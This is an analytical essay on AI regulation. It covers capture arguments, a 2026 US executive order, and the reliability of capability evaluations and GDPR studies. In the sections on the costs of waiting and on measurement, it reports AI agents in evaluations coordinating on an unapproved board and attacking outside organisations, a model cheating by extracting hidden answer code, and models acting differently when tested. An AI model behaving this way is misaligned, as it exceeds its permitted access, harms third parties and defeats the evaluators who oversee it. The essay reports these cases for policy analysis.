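Established companies may welcome a rule that hurts them if it hurts their rivals more. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is one of the most prominent people to make this argument about AI. In a 2025 speech in Seoul (FTC, 2025), he cited the economist George Stigler's 1971 theory of regulatory capture, which holds that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A large company has much to gain from keeping competitors out and can afford lobbyists. Each of its customers loses only a little and so has little reason to object, and some of the competitors don't exist yet.

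Ferguson applied the idea to AI on 15 September 2026, a few days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an industry-wide slowdown and asked for a narrow antitrust exemption so that rivals could discuss safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Ferguson as saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." A moat is whatever keeps competitors away from a company's customers. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

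Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, made a similar complaint, calling the proposal the latest attempt by "Silicon Valley incumbents" to shape AI regulation, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Cohere competes with those incumbents, so he has an interest too.

The case against the antitrust exemption is stronger than the case against regulation. If three leading developers agreed to release models half as often, they would be restricting supply like a cartel, whatever their reasons. Companies can already legally share some safety information. American antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise concerns. Even OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to let his company discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

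A safety law can spare new competitors without including an exemption. SB 53 does this through a revenue threshold, so it does little to protect established companies from competition. Requiring every developer to buy a licence before training a model would protect them much more.

Incumbents also try to prevent rules, so if their influence is a reason to distrust a regulation, it is also a reason to distrust a decision not to regulate. *Gang of 3* (Duprey, 2026), an article on an investment news site, reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang each called the White House in September 2026 to oppose AI regulation, and that a proposed federal oversight body disappeared. At the end of the month the White House instead announced a voluntary accord with the industry. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said Zuckerberg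 had begun thinking about what became the accord during a state dinner the week before.

### How much regulation the sceptics would accept

People who worry about innovation disagree about what the law should do instead. Some want no new rules for AI developers. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's adviser on AI until March 2026, thought the dangers of the newest models were real and called for better defences. But according to The Straits Times' *Who killed Trump’s AI order?*, he said government approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because developers were already holding back their most dangerous models. That argument depends on every developer continuing to hold such models back.

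Others would use existing law, or narrow rules for particular industries. Ferguson told lawmakers in 2025 that the FTC would not regulate AI until after problems occurred (The Record, *FTC’s Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won’t regulate AI until after problems occur*). His predecessor, Lina Khan, who led the agency under President Biden, also argues that existing law can deal with dangerous or defective AI products. ITIF would repeal the AI Act and replace it with narrow rules for each sector. That would still require new legislation, but banking rules would cover a bank's use of AI, and medical rules would cover a hospital's.

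A third group accepts some duties for the leading developers. Lorica generally prefers existing law, but he would require these companies to secure their training systems, watch for unauthorised activity by AI agents and report serious incidents. He also wants independent evaluators to have access to internal models. Dean Ball also belongs to this group, because he supports reporting by the developers that use the most compute.

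Draghi doesn't fit fully into any of these groups. The pause he proposed would have suspended the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring but kept the duties for general-purpose models. Sacks mainly opposed government review of frontier models. Legislators who cite both men in support of "less regulation" still have to decide which rules they want to reduce.

### The order Trump withdrew in May 2026

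Some opponents objected even to a voluntary review. In spring 2026, the White House wrote an early draft of Executive Order 14409 that would have let developers give the government up to 90 days of early access to their most capable models. The immediate reason for the draft was Anthropic's Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws unusually quickly. Like the final order, the draft ruled out mandatory licensing.

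Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May, but he called off the ceremony when some of the invited heads of the largest AI companies were already travelling to Washington. He didn't want the order to endanger America's lead over China, and said, "I really thought that could've been a blocker" (Gold and Holmes, 2026, *White House postpones executive order on AI*).

According to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, Sacks at first indicated that he could accept the draft, but he began raising objections the night before the ceremony and called Trump that morning. The Washington Post reported that Musk and Zuckerberg had also helped change the president's mind. Musk denied this, and Meta said that Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after the cancellation.

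Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump* reports that opponents argued companies would feel obliged to seek clearance regardless of the draft's wording, because they would fear the consequences of not doing so. Sacks added that the reviews could delay even small updates. Officials replied that the draft covered only frontier models and would not apply to minor updates.

Sacks also feared that a later administration would use the system more harshly. Officials pointed out that the order would not bind a future president, who could write a stricter one anyway. That is true, but a president who inherited a working set of tests and a trained staff could introduce mandatory reviews much faster than one starting from nothing.

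The industry was divided. Lehane broadly supported the draft, while other companies wanted to cut the 90 days to 14.

On 2 June, Trump signed a nearly identical order that reduced the period to 30 days and added the secretary of commerce to the officials whom the agencies must consult. The text published by the White House still begins with the statement that the United States refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Sean Cooksey, a former lawyer to the vice president who now works for the lobbying firm BGR, called the shorter period a minor win for the industry. He said Sacks won the battle over the delay but "lost the war".

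The extra 60 days in a 90-day review, compared with a 30-day one, could matter to a company in a close race. If a developer finishes a new model every 120 days, a 90-day review takes up three-quarters of that time, compared with a quarter for a 30-day review. The review would add less delay if the developer was going to spend those weeks on its own tests anyway.

Critics on both sides remained unhappy with the signed order. Senator Bernie Sanders said it did almost nothing to protect Americans, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntary nature a fiction (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

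### What waiting can cost

The case for waiting to regulate depends on society being able to learn about a danger without suffering unacceptable harm. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported the following month that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

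At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

The models attacked organisations that had not agreed to take part in the tests. The incidents were not catastrophes, and both companies investigated and disclosed them. A rule for hiring, lending or medicine would not have helped, because nobody was using the models for those purposes.

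Ferguson instead said on 25 September that the United States should use existing legal tools, and suggested that developers should be liable for what their agents do, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. He also said that audits of such incidents had shown the systems following instructions. That claim is hard to reconcile with METR's account of the unapproved message board, but his argument for liability doesn't depend on that claim.

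Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, as long as they can pay for the damage. If a company worth $20 billion risks causing $200 billion in harm, it can lose at most a tenth of that, so it has too little reason to spend on prevention. Compulsory insurance could help, but Lorica doubts that insurers can price risks with so little history.

A legislature that waits for a disaster also can't respond at once. Illinois passed its frontier AI law in July 2026, but the audit duties don't begin until January 2028. If legislators took a year after a disaster to write a similar law, the first audits would start about two and a half years after the harm. Legislators might also write the law in anger, so people who care about innovation have reason to fear a law drafted in the month after an attack on the power grid more than one drafted calmly beforehand.

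Early rules have also proved easier to undo than one would expect from the argument about outdated definitions. Colorado replaced its AI law before it took effect, and the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems. Legislatures cannot similarly reverse the release of a pathogen, or of a dangerous model that thousands of people have downloaded.

Some of the companies that such rules would cover have asked for them. OpenAI has suggested that Britain replace its sector-by-sector approach with rules specific to AI, according to Mondaq. In his September essay, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly and have outside evaluators check that companies keep their safety commitments. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk all posted their support, though Musk evidently did not want a federal regulator.

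The capture argument is a reason to doubt these companies' motives, but they also know more than outsiders about what their models can do. Their voluntary promises have limits too, since a company can support outside testing in general and still decline it when a launch is near. Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release, which Mondaq describes as a first for a major model.

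### The evidence dilemma

A report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, calls the choice between acting early and waiting an "evidence dilemma". Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that a premature response may entrench ineffective policies, while delay may leave society exposed to serious risks. They propose that early rules should produce the evidence that later ones need. They see SB 53 as such a law, because it makes developers disclose how they manage risks and gives public bodies some power to check. Scott Singer, the lead writer, also co-wrote the California report that first set out this approach, so the two reports are not independent support for it.

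A simple calculation shows what such a rule has to achieve. Let *C* be its yearly cost, *H* the cost of a disaster, *p* the yearly probability of that disaster without the rule, and *f* the fraction by which the rule reduces the probability. The rule pays for itself if

*p* × *f* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose a disaster would cost $50 billion. A set of safety requirements that costs $200 million a year and cuts the disaster's probability, *p*, by 10% is worthwhile if *p* is above 4%. A reporting rule that costs $20 million but cuts the probability by 1% has the same break-even point, so its lower cost alone does not make it the better rule.

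The reporting rule has an advantage if legislators learn from it. If the reports help them design better requirements that cut the probability by 30% for the same $200 million, those requirements are worthwhile once *p* exceeds about 1.3%. The reports may also show that *p* is tiny and that no further rules are needed, which should appeal to sceptics. The $20 million achieves very little if nobody reads the reports.

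Sacks's worry about permanent institutions applies here too. An agency that collects reports may keep collecting them after they stop being useful, or may treat each one as a reason to ask for more power. A legislature could limit this risk by giving the reporting duty an end date, so that someone has to argue for renewing it.

A reporting duty can also fail because the developer doesn't know what its own models have done. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th, but OpenAI didn't find until the 20th that its agents had probably carried it out. A law requiring OpenAI to report what it knew would have produced no report during those four days. To get the information sooner, the law would also have had to require the company to monitor its agents, a duty Lorica accepts despite his general caution about regulation.

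## Can capability be measured well enough to carry legal duties?

Uncertain tests can be good enough for a reporting duty, because officials can read the caveats along with the results. A capability threshold reduces a test result to a yes or a no. A developer whose model meets the threshold may have to delay a product or pay for expensive safeguards, and it can ask a court whether the test justified the decision.

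A measurement that carries legal duties should be valid, repeatable, hard to game and timely. A roadside breath test for alcohol meets all four requirements. The alcohol in a driver's breath is closely related to how much they have drunk, and a second officer with another device gets nearly the same reading. The driver can do little at the roadside to lower the number, and the result arrives before they set off again. Tests of AI models have problems with each of these requirements. Even the Frontier Model Forum, which favours capability thresholds, says it is an open question how to determine that a model has crossed one.

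### Ten attempts at a simulated attack

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

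Suppose a law imposed duties on any model that can complete this attack at least half the time. The early version seems to fall below the line and the newer one above it, but ten runs are too few to be sure. The usual formula for error bars makes them too narrow in small tests, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed with simulated data. If a model fails all ten runs, the formula gives an error of zero, as if an eleventh failure were certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods or the Wilson interval. For a success rate *p* in *n* runs, the 95% Wilson interval is

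[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96.

For 3 successes in 10 runs, this gives (0.3 + 0.192 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it gives (0.6 + 0.192 ± 0.359) / 1.384, or about 31% to 83%. Both intervals include 50%, so the test can't show whether either version is above or below the line. With ten runs, the interval excludes 50% only if the model succeeds at most once or at least nine times.

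The ten runs are also weak evidence that the newer version is better. If two equally capable versions completed nine of 20 runs between them, the newer one would complete at least six of the nine about 18% of the time by chance. AISI's other evidence is that the newer version completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the early version had never completed it.

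More runs would narrow the interval, but a model that succeeded in 60% of its runs would need about 97 of them before the whole interval was above 50%. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per run, so 97 runs could use 9.7 billion tokens. Those runs would also reduce uncertainty about the model's performance on only one network. AISI had only two networks, and the same model might do much better or worse on a third.

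A 50% success rate may be the wrong threshold. An attacker who succeeds in 30% of attempts and can make ten has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, provided the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures. On a well-run network, somebody probably would. AISI's test networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model started with access to the network. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies, but couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

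A failed test can be just as hard to interpret. The Cooling Tower test simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but the early version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer systems it had to get through first, so its failure was weak evidence about whether it could attack the equipment.

### How scoring and set-up change the result

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that the model often cheated. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) reported three estimates of the model's time horizon, which differ only in how METR scored the cheating.

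| How METR scored attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If a law set the threshold at 40 hours, a normal working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below it with cheating scored as failure, and above it with cheating scored as success or discarded. Each method has some merit. A model that cheats hasn't done the task, but it might have been able to do it without cheating, so scoring the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Scoring it as a success credits the model with the wrong skill, although a regulator worried about cyberattacks might care about a model's ability to break into a test. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks, and the resulting interval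 runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, because the long-term trend and other benchmark scores suggested the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That judgement seems sensible, but a court reviewing it would be weighing an expert opinion based partly on scores the developer supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

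The wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, METR believes. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

A model's measured capability also depends on its harness, the program that presents tasks to the model, manages its memory and carries out its chosen actions. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. When ARC Prize set Astra to low reasoning effort, the gap was wider, at 17.5% and 98.0%. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. The games don't test skill with weapons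 or hacking, but they show how much a harness can change a score.

OpenAI had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of the history when the history grew too long. Changing those two settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

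News reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different harnesses. The Next Web, which had made the same mistake in its own coverage, reported in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the comparable figures were 62.7% and 7.8%.

ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses, because the common one allows fair comparisons and the company's own shows what its customers can get from the model. The higher figure is more useful for a law about dangerous capabilities, because attackers will choose whichever harness works best. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) quotes one definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". By that definition, a low score may only mean that the testers didn't get the model to try properly.

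OpenAI had good reason to look for settings that raised its score on a famous benchmark, but it would have much less reason to do so if a high score brought legal duties. A developer could keep a model below the threshold by using a basic harness and not looking for a better one, and it wouldn't have to cheat or break any rule to do this.

### Errors in the test itself

A legislature might prefer to write a well-known benchmark into law. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, would have been a natural choice for software skills in 2024. Three experts had independently reviewed each problem, and developers routinely reported their scores when they released new models.

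In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the version of the benchmark it had created, and stopped using it. The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these problems had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the 138, the automatic checks rejected working solutions that were not written in a particular way. In 18.8%, they checked for functions that the problem description never mentioned. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

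That makes about 82 flawed problems out of 500. If no model could pass any of them and the other problems were sound, the highest possible score would be 84%, and a law with a threshold of 85% might never have applied to anyone. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, so models were getting close to that limit.

The audit also found that scores could be too high, because they could reflect memory as well as skill. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original solutions or details of the problem descriptions word for word, which suggests that it had been trained on them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the checks required an option that the description did not explicitly mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had already learned about the option from the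 software's release notes.

Keeping test problems secret prevents models from learning the answers, but it also makes errors harder to find. OpenAI took 18 months to publish the flaws in a benchmark that anyone could inspect. The American government's classified cyber benchmark has no outside validation, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* points out.

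### Tests with people

The thresholds for biological weapons mostly concern what people can do with a model's help. Anthropic's lower threshold, for example, depends on whether a model significantly helps someone with basic technical training. A test of the model alone can't establish this, because the person has to ask useful questions, notice wrong answers and do the laboratory work.

The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22% on parts of it, novices with access to AI models scored 28%, and the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. The novices may have used older models, which would explain some of the difference, but they probably also failed to get the best answers their models could give.

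Two studies published in February 2026 found very different results on how much language models help novices. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

The other study took place in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to have only the internet. Participants worked alone in four-hour sessions over eight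 weeks, on tasks that modelled the steps needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the difference could easily be chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, one of the three tasks (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. In a further analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures even when they didn't finish.

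The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks. It also makes a fourfold improvement like the one in the computer study unlikely for laboratory work of this kind. But it doesn't show that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues chose the trial's size expecting success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

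The study's other limits could lead it to overstate or understate the risk. The laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, and the participants did the steps as separate exercises, so the whole project would be harder for somebody working alone. But the participants had only four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, so a determined attacker might learn to use the models better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

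The result may also be out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans in November 2026, analysed the participants' conversations with the models. The mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA, while 2026 models were more accurate. It would take another trial to find out whether newer models help novices more. They might if bad advice was what held the novices back, but better advice would make less difference if the main obstacle was manual skill.

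A new trial would face the same problem with timing. Hong and colleagues' laboratory study lasted eight weeks, and OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model before it ended. The laboratory work finished in August 2025, and the results were published six months later. Executive Order 14409 allows the American government at most 30 days of early access to a model, about half the length of that study. A regulator can run a quick test of the model in that time, but is unlikely to have results from a realistic test with people before release.

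Researchers could use the slow trials to check the quick tests. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring how much AI helps people on both a safe substitute task and the dangerous task it stands for, then calculating the correlation across many such pairs. The paper recommends a minimum correlation of 0.25, based on standards in behavioural science. At that level, results on the substitute task account for only about 6% of the variation in results on the dangerous task. A correlation of 0.25 may justify further research on a test, but it is far too low for deciding who has legal duties.

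### Acting on a result that is uncertain

Supporters of capability thresholds can reply that the law often relies on imperfect tests. Police in many countries use a roadside breath test to decide whom to take for a more accurate one. Medicines regulators approve drugs based on trials that can miss rare side effects. They also put the burden of proof on the manufacturer, so an inconclusive trial usually keeps a drug off the market.

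A legislature could give AI developers a similar burden of proof, requiring them to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless they can rule that out. OpenAI did much the same voluntarily. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical level for cybersecurity, and that it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI confirmed the designation on 1 September, so by its own assessment the precaution was justified. Waiting for confirmation would have left the model under weaker controls for more than three weeks.

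This rule catches more dangerous models but also raises more false alarms. In the invented results below, developers test 100 models, ten of which are actually above a threshold.

| | Test clearly above the line | Test inconclusive | Test clearly below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 models really above | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 90 models really below | 3 | 27 | 60 |

If duties apply only when a model's test result is clearly above the threshold, the law misses five dangerous models and burdens three harmless ones. If duties also apply when the result is inconclusive, the law misses only one dangerous model but burdens 30 harmless ones. If each false alarm costs a developer $20 million in unnecessary safeguards and delay, the 27 extra false alarms cost $540 million, or $135 million for each of the four additional dangerous models caught. That would be a low price for catching a model that could help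 someone black out a large region, but a high one if the worst the model could do was deface some websites.

The two rules also give developers different incentives to test. In the simulated attack example, if the law required proof that a model was above the 50% line, a model that succeeded in 8 of 10 runs would be exempt, because its 95% interval starts at 49%. Its developer would have no reason to test further. Under the "cannot rule out" rule, a model with 3 successes in 10 runs would be subject to the duties, because its interval reaches 60%. Its developer would have a reason to test further, because 30 successes in 100 runs would narrow the interval to between 22% and 40% and make the model exempt.

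However, a developer could get a clear result below the line by using a poor harness. Testing also can't rule out a capability completely, because someone may later find a better way to prompt the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes how hard it is to prove with high confidence that a system can't do a dangerous task. If "rule out" meant certainty, nearly every frontier model would be over the line. The capability threshold would then cover much the same models as a compute threshold, but only after months of expensive tests. The law would have to define how much doubt is acceptable, for example by requiring that the upper end of the interval stay below the line in a specified test.

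It is often hard to tell afterwards whether a precaution was needed. Hindustan Times reports that in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. The laboratory trial then found no significant benefit from models of that period. This suggests the danger was smaller than some had feared, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The companies also had safeguards in place by the time their models began to give better advice.

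Companies that apply precautions voluntarily can decide how far to take them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company is "treating" all three models in the family, including the smallest and cheapest, as High capability in both cybersecurity and biology. If the law required such precautions for every model a small company couldn't afford to test thoroughly, the company might abandon those models instead.

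### What would settle the question

The easiest improvement would be an agreed standard for elicitation, the effort that testers make to bring out a model's full ability. It would specify the harness, the tools, the number of attempts, the token budget and whether the safety filters are off. AISI limits its shorter cyber tests to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare models over several years, and accepts that this understates what new models can do. Even with this limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so the tests could no longer show how capable it was. A standard could require one result with a fixed token budget, for comparing models, and another from the strongest set-up the testers can build, to which the legal threshold would apply.

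Any result would also need an expiry date. The jump from 3 to 6 successes on AISI's simulated network came from a newer version of a model that AISI had already tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and that findings should lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

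With a standard in place, two teams could independently test whether the same 20 models cross the threshold. If they agreed on 19, a court could reasonably rely on either team. If they agreed on only 13, the threshold would be too arbitrary for fines. There is some encouraging evidence about trends. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and it calculated a similar figure of 4.2 months from METR's software tasks. But a legal threshold depends on the level a particular model has reached, and two teams can disagree about that even when they agree on how fast models are improving.

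The hardest question is whether test scores predict harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says the link between test results and real-world harm is difficult to model and that most assessments examine one model in isolation. The July attack on Hugging Face involved hundreds of agents that exchanged messages, so a test of a single agent might have given little warning.

Researchers could compare models' test scores with their later involvement in cyberattacks and other incidents, but they would have to allow for how widely people use each model. A weak model with 100 million users may be involved in more attacks than a strong one with a million. Safeguards would also distort the comparison. If high scores lead developers to restrict their most dangerous models, those models may cause few incidents, and the tests will look useless even though they prompted the restrictions.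 To separate these effects, researchers would need to know which version of a model was involved, what safeguards it had and how it scored before the incident. Regulators could start collecting this information now by asking for it in every incident report.

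## How much have European digital rules reduced innovation?

Nobody can yet measure the AI Act's full effect on innovation in Europe, because many of its duties are recent and those for high-risk systems haven't started. The best evidence comes from an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has restricted how companies collect and use personal data since May 2018. Studies suggest that Europe lost some investment and new products because of GDPR, especially from young companies that relied on data. The loss looks too small to explain why Europe trails the United States in technology.

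Researchers can't observe a Europe without GDPR, so most of them compare Europe with another region. Suppose European start-ups sign 100 funding deals a month before the law and 90 afterwards, while American start-ups go from 100 to 110. The estimated effect is

(90 − 100) − (110 − 100) = −20 deals a month.

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that European deals would have grown as fast as American ones if the law hadn't existed.

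There are two reasons to doubt that assumption for GDPR. The law applies to any company that handles EU residents' data, wherever it is based, so it may have hurt American start-ups as well. The comparison would then understate the damage. But investors may also have moved money from Europe to the United States. If the ten deals that Europe lost in the example all went to American start-ups, the estimate of 20 would be double Europe's real loss, and the number of deals worldwide would be unchanged.

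### Investment in start-ups

Jia, Jin and Wagman's *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), written four months after the law took effect, found that weekly venture deals in the EU had fallen 17.6% relative to the United States. The published version, which used data from January 2014 to April 2019, found a larger drop of 26.1% in monthly deals, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) by INFORMS, the academic society whose journal published the study. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results, so a boom in American venture investment can't be the whole explanation.

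The drop was larger for companies that relied heavily on data (31%) and for those under three years old (30.3%). This supports the view that GDPR caused it, because a general slump in European investment would have been less likely to hit data companies hardest. The effect was stronger in the first six months than in the next six, so some of it may have come from investors waiting to see how regulators would apply the law.

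A follow-up study, summarised in NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), used 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019 to examine which investors cut back. EU deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to American deals, and the amount invested fell by 13%. The study found no statistically significant decline among EU investors.

American investors seem to have pulled back because they found European companies harder to judge under an unfamiliar law. It is less likely that compliance costs ruined the prospects of European start-ups, because European investors would have noticed too. After May 2018, the average distance between lead investors and the EU companies they backed fell by 14%, and more Americans joined deals that Europeans led. The American retreat also eased over time.

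By one estimate, a single law cost the EU about $1.6 billion a year in American investment. Over the past decade, venture capital averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States. With a GDP of roughly $15 trillion, the EU would need another $75 billion a year to match the American rate. The estimated loss is about 2% of that gap. European rules as a whole may have cost several times as much, since the estimate covers only one law and one group of investors, but even five times as much would be only about a tenth of the gap.

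### The missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reported a much larger effect, using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. Around 600,000 apps disappeared in the quarter when GDPR took effect, up from about 100,000 a quarter before. By the end of 2018 the store had shrunk by about a third, and launches of new apps had fallen by 47.2%.

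The apps that disappeared around the start of GDPR had only about 3.3% of total usage. The launches that never happened could matter more, because developers can't easily predict which apps will succeed. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps reaching 100,000 installations within a year fell by 40%. It would have stayed about the same if GDPR had deterred only apps that nobody wanted. The researchers estimated that in the long run users would lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

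The study has no usable control group. In the year after GDPR took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared, as did between 37.7% and 50% of apps from developers in six countries outside the EU, including Japan and India. Janßen and colleagues think this shows how far the law reached, but a cause unrelated to GDPR could also explain it.

A 2022 critique from the University of Oxford proposed Google's removal of outdated apps, rather than GDPR, as an explanation for the exits from its app store. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet a minimum technical standard, and in 2018 it carried out the first large removal of outdated apps in the store's ten years. The store lost 116,654 apps in a single day in late March, almost two months before GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and the total in its store barely changed at the time. Janßen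 and colleagues had concluded that Google's policy changes came too early or too late to explain the exits, but according to the Oxford critique, they missed this one.

They also pointed out that apps asking for sensitive data, such as a user's location or contacts, were almost twice as likely as other apps to disappear within a quarter (29.7% against 15.6%). But Google was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy, so the difference isn't good evidence of GDPR's effect.

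The fall in launches is stronger evidence of GDPR's effect than the exits are. Launches in Apple's store also fell by about half by late 2018, which Google's clean-up can't explain. But there is no group of developers unaffected by GDPR to compare with, and the app boom may have been ending anyway, since launches in Google's store kept falling, to about 60,000 a quarter in 2020.

Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These answers link the decisions to the law more directly than the store data do, but the survey missed developers who had gone out of business.

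None of these figures includes the value of privacy. About 50% of new apps asked for at least one sensitive permission before GDPR and 44% afterwards, although part of that decline had started earlier. A count of apps also gives every lost app equal weight. The Oxford critique describes clones that copy a paid app's code and add advertising trackers. Losing one of these clones lowers the count but probably leaves users better off.

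### Costs for ordinary companies

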